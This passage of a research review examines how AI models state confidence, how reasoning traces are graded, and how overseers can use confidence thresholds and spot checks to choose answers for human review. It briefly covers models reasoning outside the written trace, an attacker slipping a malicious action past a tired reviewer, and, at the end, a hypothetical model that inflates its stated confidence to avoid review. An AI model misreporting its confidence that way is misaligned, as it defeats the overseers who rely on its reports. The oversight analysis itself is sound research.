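| RLCR | 0.824 | 0.145 | 0.694 | 0.312 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.863 | 0.086 | 0.713 | 0.182 |

Each figure averages separate results for eight sets, so a model can't raise its AUROC just by recognising which set is harder. On maths, most of the training improved both sorting and calibration. The exception, C3RL, reduced calibration error but made sorting worse.

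The gains were smaller on subjects other than maths. CalibSFT alone nearly halved the calibration error there, but AUROC fell from 0.657 to 0.612, so the stated probabilities became more realistic on average but less useful for identifying wrong answers. RLCR improved AUROC by 0.037, compared with 0.105 on maths. Even the best combination for separating right from wrong answers, CalibSFT followed by a method called ReDoubt, reached an AUROC of only 0.739 on these subjects, with a calibration error of 0.189. This fits what Yax and colleagues found, since a model can learn its success rate on familiar problems without learning to recognise its errors elsewhere.

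Wang and colleagues report that calibration error fell during RLCR training but AUROC did not improve. Oddly, the trained model's average AUROC on the maths tests was about 0.10 higher than the untrained model's. The two models answered different shares of the questions correctly, so some of this difference may come from which answers were right rather than from better confidence estimates.

In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) trained models to state one confidence before reasoning and another after. On a set of maths problems, this gave a 7-billion-parameter model the best AUROC and a calibration error 52.5% lower than the best single-confidence method did. With a 30-billion-parameter model, the method had the best calibration error but was only competitive on AUROC. On unfamiliar science and trivia questions, they highlight that the method had the best calibration error and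 Brier score, so it is unclear whether it also separates correct from incorrect answers better there.

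## Looking for the error in the written reasoning

Most people who use a model can't see its activations, but they can often read its reasoning trace, the text it writes while working towards an answer. A trace may show that the model misread a document, counted one clue twice or reached a conclusion that doesn't match the probability it gave. Scores calculated from outcomes don't show these errors directly. But traces are easy to overinterpret, because a sentence that seems to explain a failed forecast may have had no effect on the probability.

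### How to grade a set of traces

1. Before reading any traces, write the categories, with an example of each. Three useful marks are whether the model reported its evidence correctly, whether its conclusion follows from that evidence, and whether its number matches its conclusion.
2. For each forecast that turned out badly, include one with a similar stated probability that turned out well. For stated confidence, pair wrong answers with right ones.
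3. Remove the outcome and the model's name from each trace.
4. Have two people grade every trace separately, with "can't tell" as an option.
5. Calculate their agreement before they discuss any differences.
6. Compare how often each fault appears in the good and bad cases.

The successful forecasts serve as controls. If graders find an inference error in 60% of the failed forecasts and 55% of the successful ones, the errors are only weak evidence of why the forecasts failed. With 50 traces of each kind, the standard error of the difference is about 10 percentage points, so only a large gap would be informative.

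The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

Suppose each grader marks 90% of the traces as sound, and the two agree on 90% of the traces. Graders who assigned marks at random at those rates would agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of them. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.44, which is much weaker agreement than the 90% suggests.

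A model can grade more traces than people can, but its categories need as much care as theirs. In *Forecasting Supply Chain Disruptions with Foresight Learning*, Turtel, Wilczewski and Skotheim (2026) trained GPT-OSS-120B to forecast supply-chain shocks from news. An automated grader recorded which reasoning habits appeared in the model's traces before and after training. Explicit use of a base rate rose from 9% of traces to 50%, and the Brier score fell from 0.143 to 0.079.

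Before training, the model scored worse than the 0.095 it would have got by always stating the historical rate of shocks, so ignoring the base rate is a plausible cause of its original errors. But the grader recorded only whether a trace used a base rate, not whether doing so changed the forecast. Training could have corrected the probabilities and changed the written reasoning separately.

### A worked example

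Suppose a model has to forecast whether furniture supplies will suffer a shock next month. The prompt includes a base rate of 15% and the fact that port strikes are twice as likely before a shock as at other times. It also includes two articles about the same strike. The model writes this invented trace:

> Shocks follow about 15% of months. One article reports a port strike, which doubles the odds. A second article also reports a strike, which doubles them again. That makes a shock about 40% likely. Probability: 60%.

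| Part | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Correct | The base rate and the reported strike match the prompt |
| Inference | Wrong | The model counts one strike twice and reaches 41% instead of 26% |
| Step to the number | Wrong | The model concludes about 40% but states 60% |

The double-counting adds 15 percentage points and the last step adds another 19. Graders should judge each part taking the previous part as given, so they should compare the stated 60% with the model's own 41%. Comparing it with the correct 26% would penalise the double-counting twice. If the articles had reported only a vote on whether to strike, the mark for evidence would be "wrong" as well.

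The mismatch at the end suggests a mapping fault, but it could also be a slip. To call it a mapping fault, an evaluator would need to see similar exaggeration in many traces and find that recalibration removes it.

Real forecasts rarely come with likelihood ratios, so the inference is harder to grade. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) gave several models the same ten reports and the same market prices for a football match between Real Madrid and Al Hilal. GPT-4o gave Madrid a 70% chance of winning, citing its new coach and uncertain line-up. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave Madrid 79%, arguing that the injury to Al Hilal's top scorer and the gap in quality outweighed those problems.

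The market prices, scaled to add up to 100%, implied about 72% for Madrid, so each model's forecast moved away from the market in the direction of its argument. A grader could reasonably give both traces full marks, even though their forecasts differ by nine percentage points. Reading the traces doesn't show how many points an uncertain line-up should move a forecast.

### Grading models that saw the same sources

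The match is part of Prophet Arena, a benchmark that Yang and colleagues built from events on the prediction market Kalshi. Every model receives the same market prices and the same news sources, which a single search model found. A model's weak forecast therefore can't result from its own poor searching, though the models may still remember different things from training.

Claude Sonnet 4 graded the models' reasoning on five dimensions, from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent). The Brier scores cover 1,367 events, while the grades come from a smaller sample:

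| Model | Choice of sources | Extracting evidence | Combining evidence | Step to the number | Recognising uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3.69 | 3.66 | 4.14 | 3.97 | 3.94 | 0.184 |
| Grok 4 | 3.40 | 3.51 | 3.33 | 3.48 | 3.66 | 0.189 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.53 | 3.47 | 2.93 | 3.39 | 3.75 | 0.194 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.57 | 3.66 | 3.19 | 3.67 | 3.74 | 0.197 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2.97 | 2.88 | 2.29 | 2.37 | 2.87 | 0.219 |

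The strongest and weakest models differed most in combining evidence and turning it into a number. GPT-5 beat Llama 4 Scout by 1.85 and 1.60 points on those two dimensions, compared with 0.72 to 1.07 on the other three. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored the same on extracting evidence but differed by 0.95 points on combining it. Yang and colleagues conclude that once a model can find and extract evidence well, further improvement depends mostly on reasoning. The study's design partly favours this conclusion, because models given the same sources have less room to differ in choosing sources.

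As GPT-5's reasoning effort increased from minimal to medium to high, its grade for combining evidence rose from 3.26 to 3.69 to 4.14. Its Brier score barely changed, from 0.188 to 0.187 to 0.184, with a margin of error of about 0.006 on each. This is a reason for caution about the grades, since Claude may have graded fuller explanations more highly when they did little to improve the forecasts.

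Yang and colleagues also compared forecasts made with and without the prompt for detailed reasoning. They found no significant difference in Brier score for any of 12 model set-ups, and suggest that the prompt mainly produces a structured summary. If a model would have given much the same forecast without the written reasoning, that reasoning may describe a judgement the model reached in some other way.

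To check Claude's grades, people graded 170 traces with the same instructions, without seeing the model's name or Claude's grades. The two sets of grades differed by 0.42 points on average, and over 94% were within one point of each other. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Yang and colleagues don't report agreement corrected for chance. If people had given half the traces a 3 and the other half a 4, a grader that gave every trace a 3 would differ by 0.5 points on average and never by more than one.

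Yang and colleagues also varied whether the models saw news and market prices. On average, forecasts were best with both and worst with neither. Forecasts made with prices alone were almost as good as those made with both, though adding news made their quality more consistent. News seemed to help more with politics than with sport or entertainment.

On two nearly identical questions about the price of Bitcoin, asked five days apart, adding sources improved the forecasts for one date and worsened them for the other. Yang and colleagues blame unreliable price-prediction websites among the sources for July 4. But they report in one place that the sources worsened the July 4 forecasts and in another that the sources improved them, so this explanation needs checking against the original scores. The case also illustrates how easy it is to find a convincing reason for either result.

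### Sorting wrong answers by cause

Kale used human graders to examine stated confidence. Two people sorted 200 wrong answers by GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 into three categories, with a kappa of 0.92:

- Knowledge gap: the model lacked the information or openly hedged between alternatives.
- Fabricated knowledge: the model confidently invented facts or names, or misused a theorem.
- Reasoning failure: the model reasoned badly without inventing anything.

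Fabrications had the highest average confidence, at 0.837 before the model answered and 0.758 afterwards. Reasoning failures had the lowest, and knowledge gaps fell in between. This fits the finding by Bhaskara and colleagues that false memories predict worse forecasts than missing ones do.

However, the definitions partly guarantee this order. An answer counts as a fabrication only if the model was confident, while open hedging counts as a knowledge gap. The high kappa shows that the graders applied the definitions consistently, not that the categories identify causes. Misusing a theorem, for example, could be faulty inference. A better test would define fabrication only by whether the model invented something, and remove all expressions of certainty before graders sort the answers.

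The sample also contains no right answers, so the 0.758 has no baseline. Kale capped each output at 450 tokens, so some of the apparent reasoning failures may be solutions that were cut off.

None of the categories corresponds to a mapping fault, because Kale's graders were explaining wrong answers, not wrong probabilities.

Kale's Marathi experiments give evidence about missing knowledge without requiring anyone to interpret a trace. For Claude, as for GPT-5.4, translation hurt calibration much less than local questions did. Translating the trivia raised the calibration error of Claude's pre-answer confidence from 0.071 to 0.122. On the 201 questions that native speakers wrote about local events, the error was 0.378 and AUROC was 0.558, compared with an AUROC of 0.656 on the English trivia.

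Answering the local questions reduced calibration error to 0.255 for Claude and from 0.421 to 0.287 for GPT-5.4. But AUROC reached only 0.616 and 0.579, so the models still had trouble telling their right answers from their wrong ones.

### Confidence before and after reasoning

One might hope that the change in a model's confidence as it reasons would identify the type of error. In Kale's sample it didn't, since the changes did not differ significantly between the three categories (p = 0.366). The effect of reasoning on confidence depended on the model and the subject:

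| Model and subject | Calibration error before, after | AUROC before, after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, maths | 0.381, 0.315 | 0.719, 0.751 |
| GPT-5.4, logic | 0.483, 0.286 | 0.679, 0.690 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, maths | 0.188, 0.108 | 0.500, 0.791 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, logic | 0.341, 0.472 | 0.767, 0.695 |

On maths problems, Claude's confidence before answering was no better than chance at predicting success, but its confidence afterwards was quite informative. On logic puzzles, answering made its confidence worse on both measures, and its Brier score rose from 0.316 to 0.456. Kale scored both sets of confidence against the same answers, so a change in accuracy can't explain the rise.

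Kale suggests that a long piece of reasoning can create false certainty. Another possible explanation is that the second prompt presented the answer as Claude's own, which tends to raise a model's stated confidence. An evaluator could separate these explanations by showing Claude the same answer with and without the reasoning, and by presenting it as Claude's own in some trials and someone else's in others.

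Models from late 2024 and early 2025 had a similar problem. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Reasoning about Uncertainty* that these models became more overconfident when they reasoned for longer, especially on questions they got wrong. The researchers then supplied the trace and asked for a new confidence estimate, in some versions also asking the model to look for flaws. This improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 but worsened it for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Those models are now old, but the test is easy to repeat on newer ones.

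An evaluator can also measure uncertainty partway through a trace. Zhao (2026), in *Entropy Trajectory Shape Predicts LLM Reasoning Reliability*, stopped small models after each step of a maths solution, sampled five final answers from that point, and measured how much they varied. On 1,319 school maths problems, Qwen2.5 7B was right 93.2% of the time when the answers never became more varied from one step to the next, and 81.7% otherwise. On 500 harder problems, the figures were 63.7% and 30.4%.

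If the answers suddenly become more varied after a step, that step is a good place to start looking for an error. For an event forecast, the evaluator can instead ask the model for a probability after each step. If the furniture trace is an accurate record, those probabilities should be about 15%, 26%, 41% and 60%.

Zhao also calculated a confidence from the model's token probabilities at each step. The calibration error of this confidence rose from 0.186 at the first step to 0.312 at the eighth. The rise may be due to harder problems rather than to calibration getting worse as a solution goes on, because only longer solutions have an eighth step, and harder problems probably have longer solutions.

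### Why the first wrong step may not be the cause

Graders often look for the first wrong step in a trace, and models can now do much of this work. In *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations*, Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.6 to find the first wrong step in answers to maths and logic problems. People checked 180 of its judgements and agreed with 93.9% of them. But a step can be wrong without affecting the final answer.

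Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningFlow*, turned 1,260 traces into networks in which each step is linked to the earlier steps it uses. For the three reasoning models they studied, the wrong steps divided as follows:

- 79.6% did not feed into a final answer, often because the model abandoned that line of reasoning.
- 6.0% fed into a final answer that was right anyway.
- 14.4% fed into a wrong final answer.

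Models also correct many of their mistakes as they go. When a model explicitly corrected an earlier statement, the new statement was right 84% of the time, compared with 64% for the original. Some false statements are deliberate, such as the starting assumption in a proof by contradiction. A grader should therefore work backwards from the final answer and mark only the steps that the answer depends on.

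The 79.6% may be too high. A model drew most of the links, and it scored 0.646 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both missed and invented links. A missed link can make an error look unused when it affected the answer. The figures also come from maths and science problems, where an answer is either right or wrong. In a forecast, a wrong step could shift the probability by a few points without changing the conclusion, so a larger share of errors might matter.

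Lee and colleagues also hid one step from the model's attention, measured how much the probabilities of the words in a later step changed, and compared the results with the links in the text. This measure predicted the links hardly better than assuming that every step depends on the ones just before it. A sentence that begins with "therefore" may depend less on the stated reason than it seems to. But the measure may also be unreliable for steps that are far apart, so the comparison doesn't show that the written links are false.

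### Editing a step and running the model again

A more direct way to test whether a step matters is to change it and let the model finish again. Wen and colleagues give an example from a puzzle in which players swap positions. A Llama model correctly wrote that Alice was the right midfielder and that she swapped with Claire, but then wrote that Claire was now the left midfielder. It had given "left" a probability of 77% and "right" 22%. The model's final answer was left midfielder when the researchers let it continue from "left", and right midfielder, the correct answer, when they let it continue from "right".

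They also changed the first word of the model's final sentence from "At" to "After" or "Now". The answer stayed the same, so it depended on the step about Claire's position rather than on that word.

For a stated probability, an evaluator can:

1. Keep the trace up to the suspect step and delete everything after it.
2. Let the model finish from there at least ten times and average the probabilities it states.
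3. Correct the step without adding a new conclusion, and repeat.
4. As a control, reword the original step without changing its meaning, and repeat.
5. Compare the three averages.

In the furniture trace, the evaluator would replace the second doubling with a note that both articles cover the same strike. The corrected reasoning supports odds of 0.35, or 26%. In the original trace, the final step multiplied the odds by about 2.1, from 0.71 to 1.5, or 60%. If the final step multiplies the corrected odds by the same amount, the model will state odds of about 0.75, or 43%. An average near 43% would suggest that the trace contained two separate faults. If the average stays near 60%, the written double-counting probably didn't produce the original number.

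The correction should use only facts already in the prompt. If it adds a fact the model lacked, an improvement may come from that fact and is no longer evidence of faulty inference. The test also works only with a model that will continue from an edited trace, and even then the model may return to its original argument.

Rerunning a correct step can show that the model doesn't always get it right. Wen and colleagues chose questions on which the model's repeated answers often disagreed, took answers that contained no wrong steps, and regenerated individual steps ten times each. Among the tenth of steps that their method rated most uncertain for Llama on maths problems, the riskiest in each answer went wrong 31% of the time on average. A grader who read only the original trace would have concluded that the model could do these steps reliably.

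In another experiment, GPT-5.6 inspected the most uncertain tenth of the steps and explained any errors to the original model, which then revised its answer. Llama's accuracy on 100 precalculus problems rose to 51%, compared with 43% from a majority vote among its own answers. Feedback could therefore fix some of the errors, but the result doesn't show what caused them, because GPT-5.6 may have supplied either knowledge or reasoning that Llama lacked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that knowledge and reasoning are hard to separate on questions that need both, so they focused on maths and logic.

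### What the trace leaves out

The written reasoning may omit what caused the answer. A model might react to the order of the documents or an irrelevant detail without mentioning it. An evaluator can test for this by adding an irrelevant remark to the prompt, such as the one about a phone battery at 70% that made GPT-OSS-120B's stock forecasts less coherent. If the remark changes the average stated probability over repeated runs but never appears in the written reasoning, the reasoning omits part of the cause.

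This problem is likely to grow, because newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down. In November 2026, OpenAI researchers reported in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that this ability improves with some architecture changes and as models get better at predicting text during their initial training. They also found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase a model's control over its written reasoning. The researchers consider both abilities imperfect proxies for how well people can monitor a model through its reasoning, but they expect such monitoring to become harder as models become more intelligent.

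When a model leaves an inference unwritten, the grader sees the trace go straight from the evidence to the probability. The grader should mark that step "not shown", because a missing step is not evidence that the model reasoned well. If most traces get this mark, the evaluator will learn more by changing the facts in the prompt or training a probe on the activations than by adding another grader.

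## Deciding how far oversight can rely on stated confidence

People who oversee a model rarely have time to check everything it does. They usually let it act on its own when its stated confidence reaches a threshold, such as 90%, and review the rest. This works only if the answers with low stated confidence are the ones most likely to be wrong, and a good calibration score doesn't show that they are.

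### Two systems and 200 reviews

Suppose two systems each give 1,000 answers, 800 of them right, and reviewers have time to check 200. System D states 99% confidence in 800 answers, of which 720 are right, and 95% confidence in the other 200, of which 80 are right. System E states 80% confidence in every answer.

E looks better on paper. It is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is 0.160, compared with 0.187 for D. But D has a resolution of 0.040 and E has none. If reviewers catch every error they see, a 90% threshold gives these results:

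| System | Answers below the threshold | Answers reviewed | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| D, as stated | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D, recalibrated | 200 | 200 | 120 |
| E | 1,000 | 200 at random | about 40 |

Recalibration turns D's 99% into 90% and its 95% into 40%, so the threshold now selects the right 200 answers. E is already calibrated, so recalibration can't improve it. All of E's answers fall below the threshold, and reviewers have to choose among them at random.

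An overseer who can review only 200 answers could get the same result from D without recalibrating, by reviewing the 200 with the lowest confidence. Recalibration is still useful for estimating how many errors remain in the 800 unreviewed answers. D's stated confidence of 99% implies 8 errors among them, but there are 80.

### Where to put the threshold

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a threshold from costs. Suppose an answer is right with probability q, an error costs L, a review costs c, and a reviewed answer is still wrong with probability r. Accepting the answer costs (1 − q)L on average, and reviewing it costs c + rL. Review is cheaper when:

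q < 1 − r − c/L

If an error costs $100, a review costs $5 and 5% of reviewed answers are still wrong, the confidence threshold below which review pays is 90%. If an error costs $20, the threshold falls to 70%, and if an error costs $5, review never pays. Using a single threshold for every task will therefore waste reviews on some tasks and let expensive errors through on others.

The formula requires the correct probability, and using D's stated numbers would give badly wrong results. When D states 95%, the formula gives an average cost of $5 for accepting an answer, but the actual average is $60.

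It also treats r as the same for every answer, although reviewers probably miss more errors when there are more to find. If they instead catch a fixed share s of the errors and never make a right answer wrong, review is worthwhile when q < 1 − c/(sL). With the same values of c and L and reviewers who catch 80% of errors, the threshold is about 94%.

When reviewers can't check every answer, the chance of error may not be the best way to rank answers for review. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that priority should also depend on the harm an error would do, whether a reviewer could fix it, and the resources needed to check the answer. An answer with a 10% chance of causing a large loss can be more worth reviewing than one with a 50% chance of containing a harmless slip. The paper's benchmark supports this only modestly. With a review budget of 20%, ranking by chance of error alone reduced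 exposure to wrong answers almost as much as the fuller ranking. The fuller ranking did better on another measure, but that result depended on assumptions about which types of error reviewers can act on.

### What each fault calls for

If the problem is a mapping fault, as it may be for D, the overseer can recalibrate and keep the filter. The map may stop working when the questions get harder or the base rate changes, so reviewers should keep checking a random sample of the accepted answers. If D's accepted answers are still 90% right, 100 spot checks should find about 10 errors. The chance of finding 17 or more at that accuracy is only about 2%, so that many errors would be a good reason to refit the map.

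If the model lacks knowledge, the overseer should supply the missing information and then repeat the tests, because new facts can change both the answers and the confidence. Until then, it is safer to choose which questions a person reviews based on the information the model was given, not on its stated confidence. For example, a rule could require a person to review every merger forecast made without the merger agreement.

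Faulty inference often leaves a model confident in wrong answers. When it does, the overseer should stop using confidence to choose which answers to review for that task and try another signal, such as a second solver or automatic tests. If no signal works, the overseer can either review every answer or not delegate the task.

Some inference errors, such as ignoring the base rate, can leave the ranking of answers by confidence intact. The overseer can check the ranking by taking answers with known outcomes and finding what share of the errors are in the 20% with the lowest confidence. A random 20% would contain about 20% of the errors, while D's lowest-confidence 20% contains 60%.

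### How many errors the filter catches

Some confidence filters catch most of a model's errors. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) measures confidence as the probability the model gives its top answer. Across 1,218 test prompts, the model was wrong 7.3% of the time. Deferring the least confident 20% of answers left an error rate of 2.6% among the rest, so the deferred answers contained about 72% of the errors. The most confident 35% contained no errors.

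Financial questions were harder. In *Confidently Wrong*, Wang (2026) asked small models to calculate figures from company filings. Reviewing 20% of Qwen3 8B's answers caught 37% of the errors when the answers were selected using the model's own judgement of whether each was true, and 45% when they were selected using a probe. Even a perfect ranking would have caught only about 66%, because 30% of the answers were wrong and only 20% could be reviewed. The probe therefore missed more errors because of the review limit than because of its imperfect ranking.

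In Wang's data, the same threshold can also work very differently for two models. Suppose people review an answer if any of eight further attempts disagrees with it. For Qwen, they would review 17% of the answers and catch about 38% of the errors. For Llama 3.1 8B, they would review 65% and catch about 87%. The rule would miss most of Qwen's errors, and reviewers would spend most of their time on Llama's answers.

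Newer models still state high confidence in many wrong answers. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models from six labs, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, on questions where the relevant evidence was buried among other material. Of 167 wrong answers, 120 (72%) had a stated confidence of about 80 or more out of 100, and only 15 were below 50. Reviewing only answers below a threshold of 80 would have missed most of the errors. These counts don't show whether a higher threshold would have worked, since that depends on how much higher the models' confidence was in correct answers.

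### Coding agents before, during and after a task

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of filter on longer work. Three models attempted 100 difficult software tasks, and separate copies of each model then estimated the chance of success. Some copies saw only the task and the code, some saw part of the work, and some reviewed the finished patch. Another group of reviewers were told to look for bugs before estimating.

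| Model | Tasks solved | Average estimate before, after, after bug search | AUROC before, after, after bug search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 70%, 73%, 61% | 0.62, 0.58, 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99%, 77%, 62% | 0.53, 0.51, 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64%, 61%, 47% | 0.64, 0.55, 0.64 |

Seeing the finished patch didn't help any of the models tell success from failure. In one case, a copy that had seen only the task estimated a 45% chance of success, because the work depended on a technical detail the model couldn't look up. Another copy estimated 82% after seeing a plausible patch, but the patch failed. With only 100 tasks, the differences in AUROC could be due to chance, but none of these estimates would be a good filter.

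Looking for bugs lowered the estimates, which improved calibration for all three models. To find out whether it also added information, Kaddour and colleagues compared the drop on successful and failed patches. For GPT, the estimates fell about equally, by 11 percentage points on successes and 12 on failures. Platt scaling reduced the calibration error to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug search. But with an AUROC of 0.58, the rescaled estimates were probably almost all close to 35%, so they wouldn't help anyone choose which patches to review.

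The estimates fell more on failures than on successes for Gemini (18 points against 5) and Claude (16 against 8). This suggests that the bug search found some real problems, although neither difference was statistically significant.

Estimates made partway through were no better. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, but it fell about as much on tasks that succeeded as on tasks that failed. Stopping a run when confidence dropped would therefore have ended successful runs as well as failing ones.

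Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found the opposite trend on other software tasks, where each model estimated its own success after every step. The Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked. The two studies used different tasks and models, and Kaddour and colleagues asked a separate copy of the model instead of the one doing the work. Any of these differences could explain the disagreement. Both studies found that progress on a task doesn't reliably help models tell success from failure. In Barkan and colleagues' study, only four of the ten models were significantly better at this at the end than at the start.

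Asking several models offers limited protection against wrong predictions. Kaddour and colleagues had three models predict whether a task would succeed before seeing any work on it. The models agreed in 87% of cases, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

### Who should apply the threshold

An overseer could tell the model to answer only when it is confident enough. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested this by giving ten models 1 point for a right answer, 0 for declining and a penalty of λ for a wrong one. Answering is worthwhile when confidence is at least λ/(1 + λ), which is 50% for a penalty of 1 and 91% for a penalty of 10.

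The models almost never declined to answer, even with a penalty of 100. Telling them to use their confidence to decide made little difference. The researchers then applied the threshold themselves, using each model's stated confidence. On a set of very hard questions with penalties of at least 10, this improved the average score of all ten models. GPT-5 mini's score, for example, rose from −0.54 to −0.09 on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty.

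All ten models still scored below 0, the score for declining every question. Applying the threshold from outside made the decision to answer depend on each model's confidence, but that confidence was still too high for the stakes.

Barkan and colleagues judged models' decisions more favorably. They offered models a series of coding contracts that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their stated chances of success, and they did badly mainly because they overestimated those chances. The two findings may be compatible, because a $1 loss against a $1 gain is a penalty of 1, and the other study also found that models mostly acted in line with their confidence when the penalty was 5 or less. Perhaps models make reasonable choices when the possible gain and loss are equal but don't become more careful as the penalty rises.

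In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) found that models act inconsistently with their stated probabilities even without large penalties. They asked seven models for the probability of future events and then had them bet against market prices. Each model bet on the side favoured by its own probability at most 79% of the time, although most handled the same task correctly with a coin toss. Better calibration was only weakly correlated with more consistent behaviour, averaging 0.17 across the experiments. The models, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are now old, but the result is a good reason to test decisions separately from calibration.

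*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes putting a confidence threshold in the instructions and checking whether the model's behaviour matches it. An evaluator could ask the same questions at thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%. A model that follows the instruction should decline more often as the threshold rises, and the answers it still gives should be right more often. If a model fails this test, ordinary software can compare its recalibrated confidence with the threshold and route the answer accordingly.

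### Reviewers miss errors too

D catches 120 errors only if reviewers recognise every error they see. If they recognise only 60%, they catch 72 in the same 200 reviews. *READY or Not* (2026) therefore recommends measuring the success rate of human review, or at least stating it as an assumption. One way to measure it is to slip answers already known to be wrong into the review queue and count how many the reviewers find.

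More time doesn't guarantee better reviews. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, gave 106 people 48 two-option questions about law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. Participants saw an answer from GPT-4, which they knew was usually but not always right, and then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Their confidence in the model's answer rose after the research even when the answer was wrong, though it rose less than when the answer was right.

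Participants' final accuracy was 73% in one group and 74% in the other. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions, so they would have done about as well by accepting every answer without research. Many said they had found nothing to contradict the model and took this as support for its answer. Most participants were not experts in the subjects, and specialists may do better. But a review process that relies on non-experts could add 20 minutes to each answer and catch almost no errors overall.

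*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found a similar problem when 36 people oversaw AI agents. The participants ran tests and inspected the results, but often didn't produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, while their success at finding defects varied a lot. An overseer therefore can't treat a reviewer's confidence, or the amount of checking they did, as proof that the review worked.

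Reviewers also get tired. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes on the first 25 actions and then becomes 2 percentage points less reliable with each further one, down to a minimum of 20%. When the system sent this reviewer all 125 actions, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when it sent only 64% of the actions.

The simulation assumes fatigue instead of measuring it in people, so an overseer can't use it to work out how many reviews are too many. Putting the riskiest actions first should help, because the reviewer would see most of them while still fresh, and harmless ones added at the end would do less damage. That order again requires a signal that ranks actions well by risk. Turan also simulated an attacker who hides one malicious action among harmless ones. When the system sent 88% of the harmless actions to review,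 50 harmless actions were enough to get the malicious one approved 40% of the time.

The information shown to reviewers may need to depend on the type of fault. *The Clinician's Veto* (LaRocco, Tan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 136 US clinicians about AI systems that prescribe drugs. Most would not allow such a system to act alone unless it passed uncertain cases to a person. They preferred to see a summary of the competing options when a case was truly ambiguous, and no recommendation when the system lacked relevant knowledge. The survey measured preferences, not patient outcomes, but the preference for no recommendation makes sense given Recchia and colleagues' results, since a recommendation made without the relevant facts could easily mislead the reviewer. Following that preference would first require detecting that the system lacks knowledge, which is often the hardest part.

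### When few outcomes are known

Most tests for separating the three faults require knowing which answers were right. Known outcomes are scarcest where oversight matters most, because checking is expensive, results take years, or failures are so rare that nobody has a sample. Supplying facts, repeating questions and checking coherence give some information without outcomes, but none shows how often a confident answer is wrong.

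When an expert can check the answers, a small random sample is enough to estimate a model's accuracy fairly closely. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) tested how well 200 human labels could estimate GPT-5.5's accuracy on a large set of exam questions, which was 80.5%. When the labels were spread across confidence levels in proportion to the number of answers at each level, the estimate was typically off by 2.5 percentage points. A simple random sample of 200 would typically be off by about 2.8 points, so most of the precision comes from random sampling, and using the confidence levels adds a little.

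Overall accuracy is easier to estimate than the rate of rare errors among accepted answers. If reviewers check 200 accepted answers and find no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 1.5%. To show with 95% confidence that it is below 0.1%, they would need about 3,000 checks without an error.

The filter can also hide its own failures. If people review only low-confidence answers, they never learn which high-confidence answers were wrong, and a map fitted to the reviewed answers says little about the rest. Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, address this with a threshold that moves as reviewers find errors:

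1. Review every answer whose confidence is below the current threshold.
2. Review each of the other answers with a small probability, such as 10%.
3. When a review finds an error, change the threshold by η(1 − π − α)/π.

Here π is the probability that the answer would be reviewed, α is the share of errors the overseer will accept going unreviewed, and η sets the step size. Suppose α is 10% and η is 0.02. An error found below the threshold has a π of 1 and lowers the threshold by 0.002. An error found in a spot check has a π of 0.1 and raises the threshold by 0.16. The second change is much larger partly because each error found in a 10% sample represents about ten errors.

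Gibbs and colleagues prove that the expected share of errors that escape review differs from α by at most (1/η + 1/γ) divided by the expected number of errors, where γ is the spot-check probability. In this example, 1/η + 1/γ is 60, so when 2,000 errors are expected, the expected share is between 7% and 13%. The bound holds even if the model's stated confidence is uncalibrated or uninformative.

When stated confidence is a poor guide to which answers are wrong, an overseer has to review more answers to get the same guarantee. To let no more than 40% of errors through, an overseer could review D's 200 least confident answers, but would have to review E's 600 least confident.

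The method is designed for systems that make many checkable errors, and it assumes that reviewers always recognise them. It is of little use for a forecast that resolves in five years, because reviewers can't check the outcome yet. The overseer can test the model on similar questions that resolve sooner, but has to assume that the model has the same faults on both.

### When a model might misreport on purpose

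Suppose System D's internal estimates are 90% and 40%, but it states 99% and 95% to get more of its answers accepted. Its Brier score, reliability, resolution and AUROC would be the same as if a mapping fault had produced those figures, and recalibration would work on its past answers. The difference would appear later, if System D responded to the new map by stating 99% every time to avoid review. The overseer could then no longer use its stated confidence to rank its answers.

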